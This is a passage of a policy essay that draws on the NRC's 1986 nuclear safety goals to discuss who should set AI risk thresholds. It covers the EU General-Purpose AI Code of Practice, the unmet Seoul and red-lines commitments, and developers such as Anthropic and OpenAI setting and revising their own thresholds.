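The commissioners adopted two numerical objectives in 1986. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. For example, if other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year and cancer kills 2 in 1,000, a plant should add at most a 1 in 2 million yearly risk of accidental death and a 1 in 500,000 yearly risk of death from cancer.

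The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They did not claim that a slightly higher risk would be significant.

The area over which risk is averaged matters as much as the percentage. The 1982 and 1983 drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Suppose 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, 2.5 million live within 50 miles, and the plant causes one cancer death a year, always among people within 10 miles. The added risk averaged over 10 miles is 1 in 100,000, five times the limit in the earlier example. Averaging over 50 miles reduces it to 1 in 2.5 million, well within the limit. An AI threshold could similarly hide a danger if it averaged harm over a whole country when most victims belonged to one group.

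During the two-year trial, the commissioners barred their staff from using the goals in licensing, and nobody could litigate them in NRC hearings. The staff instead compared a few past decisions with the outcomes the goals would have implied. The two were mostly consistent, though this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. An AI regulator could run a similar trial with little effort by applying a proposed threshold to ten models that companies have already released. If the threshold would have stopped all ten or none, the regulator would find that out before the threshold could do any damage.

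Near the end of the process, early in 1986, NRC staff did not want the numbers to appear as separate statements in the policy, but the advisory committee did, and the commissioners kept them. They left out two other numbers, a limit on how often a reactor core should melt and a cost-benefit figure of $1,000 for each unit of radiation dose avoided. Two of the concurring commissioners added their own views. The process had taken more than seven years, even though it covered only one industry in one country and the regulator already existed.

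### What did the nuclear limits change?

The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the NRC's policy outlined acceptable levels of risk from commercial nuclear plants. These levels were goals and did not replace the NRC's regulations. In 1990 the commissioners told the staff not to use numerical risk objectives as licensing standards, because the estimates were still too uncertain. An owner would not lose a licence just because an analyst calculated 0.15% rather than 0.1%. The staff would instead use the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate.

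The policy "was not a regulation", as Travers (2001) wrote to the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, but it had practical effects. For example, it affected which improvements the NRC could require at existing plants. To require more than adequate protection, the NRC must show that a change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Under guidelines from 1995, the increase is clearly substantial if the change reduces the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 a year. If a type of reactor has a core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year, a second pump that halved it would meet this test, and the NRC would then compare the pump's benefits with its cost. No pump could achieve that reduction in a reactor with a frequency of 2 in a million a year. The goals therefore also restrain the regulator, which may be one reason an industry would accept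 them.

Turning the goals into something engineers could apply was harder. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but did not define "large". The staff tried for years to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition at this frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% limits, and the commissioners let them stop. AI thresholds that use words such as "substantial" could have the same problem, even if everyone at the roundtable was happy with the word.

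The staff relied on two other measures. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment building should fail in at most one in ten such accidents. Together these allow core damage with containment failure about once in 100,000 reactor-years. If every such failure caused a large release, the measures would allow large releases ten times as often as the guideline of one in a million reactor-years.

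The advisory committee had recommended arranging the goals in levels. It later asked that each level be consistent with the one above, but not so strict that it amounted to a new policy. The table simplifies the nuclear levels, and its AI column uses the invented figures from the earlier biological example.

| Level | Nuclear power | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| General goal | Individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health | Individuals bear no significant additional risk of an attack because of a model |
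| Limit on harm | At most 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, and likewise for cancer | At most 1 in 10,000 added to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people |
| Limit that engineers can check | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | At most 12% of novices complete the production stage with the model's help |

This structure would suit AI because the lower levels can change when the evidence changes. Between 1983 and 1986, the commissioners kept the wording of their general goals but changed or removed several of the numbers below them. An AI regulator could change the 12% after a better uplift study without asking everyone again how much danger they will accept.

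### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models, meaning large-scale risks to the public or society. After the Act became law, a Code of Practice set out in more detail how companies could comply.

Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other businesses, civil society and academia joined an online plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on them in meetings and in writing. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

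The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for providers of the most advanced ones. Leaving out key performance indicators was one of the clearest revisions, and it made it harder for outsiders to measure what companies do under each commitment. The drafters strengthened the reporting duties instead and warned participants not to expect indicators in the final version.

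The companies had better access to the drafters than other participants did. Besides the plenary, they could attend separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting, and the European Commission says the first draft drew on one of these workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised this as privileged access. The Commission had explained beforehand that the companies were the "main addressees" of the Code, and had promised to share minutes with everyone in the plenary.

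That is a reasonable argument for consulting the companies closely, since they know which tests they can run and what the tests cost. But the first workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, with only "high-level" minutes, so other participants could learn which subjects came up but not which company had asked for what. If companies pressed the drafters to drop the performance indicators, the minutes probably would not show which companies did. The Commission could have reduced the imbalance by offering civil society groups their own workshops.

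IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that technology businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, and that the Commission refused. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, the Commission planned to present the finished Code at a workshop in early July, including previously undisclosed copyright provisions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, therefore slightly overstated the role of stakeholders when she called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders".

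### Who decides how much risk is acceptable under the Code?

Companies mostly turn a roundtable's recommendations into rules themselves. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires each signatory to define measurable "risk tiers" based on what its models can do, and to justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable. The chapter itself contains no numerical limit on risk.

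| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which risks to cover | The Code specifies four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must look for others |
| Where the tiers lie | The company |
| Whether a model's risk is acceptable | The company, which must explain its reasons to the AI Office |
| Whether the company has complied with the law | The AI Office, and the courts if the company challenges it |

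Suppose one company sets its highest acceptable level at 12% of novices completing the production stage of a biological attack, and another sets it at 30%. Each then builds a model that raises the success rate to 20%. The first company has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its own. Both would be following the Code, provided their justifications were sound.

The duties that follow are fairly strict. A signatory must allow a margin of safety for mistakes in its tests, for safeguards that users get around, and for later improvements in a model's abilities. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and reassess the risk. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and estimate when its models will reach the next tier,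 so officials should get some warning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

The Code gives outside opinion a much weaker role. Each company must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. This excludes independent evaluations, which the Code covers separately. A company could comply by truthfully answering that outsiders have no influence. The Seoul commitments were just as weak on this point.

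Markus Anderljung, one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the chapter, had written with Koessler and Schuett a year earlier that regulators were the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. He may not have changed his mind, since the drafters' task was to explain duties already in the AI Act, and the Act sets no tolerable probability of harm. Legislators would have had to set one themselves or ask the Commission to do so.

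### What can the Commission enforce?

Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor Z.ai, which signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, appears on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

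According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce its risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

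These powers are much greater than those of any roundtable. However, without a common limit that a model can be shown to have exceeded, the Commission would have to argue that the company's tiers were badly chosen, its tests were poor or its safeguards were too weak, and the company's lawyers could dispute each point. In the example of the two companies, officials would have to explain why 30% is too high, the value judgement that the legislators left open.

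The Commission's page on the Code mentions no enforcement action. Little can be inferred from that yet, because the enforcement powers had been in force for only about two months by early October 2026, and investigations can start long before anyone announces them.

### What became of the governments' Seoul plan?

Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 aimed to develop proposals on thresholds before the French summit, but they had published no common thresholds by then. The OECD and the UK institute held a session near Paris in February 2025 that produced a summary of arguments. The French summit's declaration set no limits on risk, and neither Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul meeting, nor the United States signed it. The February 2026 summit in India does not appear to have produced a common threshold either.

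The companies' promise in Seoul was more specific than the ministers', and outsiders could check which companies had published safety frameworks. Nobody was assigned to check on the ministers, and each new summit's host could choose a different agenda.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried to solve this problem in September 2025 by setting a deadline. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which left them 15 months. The NRC had needed more than seven years to adopt two goals and two numbers, and the states that banned chemical weapons in 1992 had negotiated for over a decade. A short deadline can still help get ministers' attention, but the campaign had no way to make governments meet it.

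The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 was an obvious occasion to make progress, but the General Assembly had created it for discussion, not treaty negotiation, so it could at most have helped prepare for an agreement. As of early October 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed on any of the red lines the campaign wants, and they have less than three months left. The proposals from Athens have the same problem because they also depend on summits and governments to choose the limits.

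### What happens when developers keep the decision?

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change what it does when it reaches that threshold. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when a new version of its safety policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a pause by one company would do little for public safety if a less careful rival took its place.

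This may well be true. Suppose two companies each have a model whose safeguards need six more months of work. If both wait, each loses €1 billion in sales. If only one waits, it loses €5 billion to the other. Each might accept the smaller loss to avoid a disaster, but neither has much reason to accept the larger one, because its rival's model could still cause the disaster. A legal limit on both would let them wait together. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is therefore also a good argument for having somebody else set the threshold.

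It fits less well with two other promises. Anthropic had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. It has also signed the EU Code, which allows a signatory to proceed only if the risk is acceptable and makes no exception for a company that is falling behind. Anthropic could perhaps argue that the rival's behaviour affects how much risk its own model adds, but it would have to persuade the AI Office, whereas it could change its own policy without outside approval.

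On September 1, 2026, OpenAI declared that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold, the highest level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI therefore based its case for the release on these safeguards rather than on a claim that the model was harmless.

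As in this case, a capability threshold usually calls for safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing that its product was dangerous, which a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI itself defined the threshold, judged that the model had reached it, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. Newman, Raman and colleagues had raised the same objection to Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. If the safeguards fail, most of the people harmed will have had no part in these decisions.

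The strongest objection to outside thresholds is that regulators are slow. A limit that takes seven years to write would apply to models no longer in use. The levels in the nuclear policy suggest a partial answer. A government could set a tolerable level of added danger, which shouldn't need to change with every new model. Developers could then propose capability tests and safeguards to stay within that level, and the regulator could accept or reject them in weeks if it had enough specialists. Under this system, OpenAI would still have tested Astra itself, but the regulator would have decided whether its restrictions were enough.

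Regulators may also lack the knowledge to choose well, or may choose a lax limit because their government wants investment or a military lead. A roundtable can help with the lack of knowledge by bringing in people who know what the models can do. It can do less about the government's motives, though publishing the limits its participants proposed would make a lax limit harder to defend. Opponents could then challenge the government's choice in parliament and perhaps in court. They have few comparable ways to challenge a company that rewrites its own policy.
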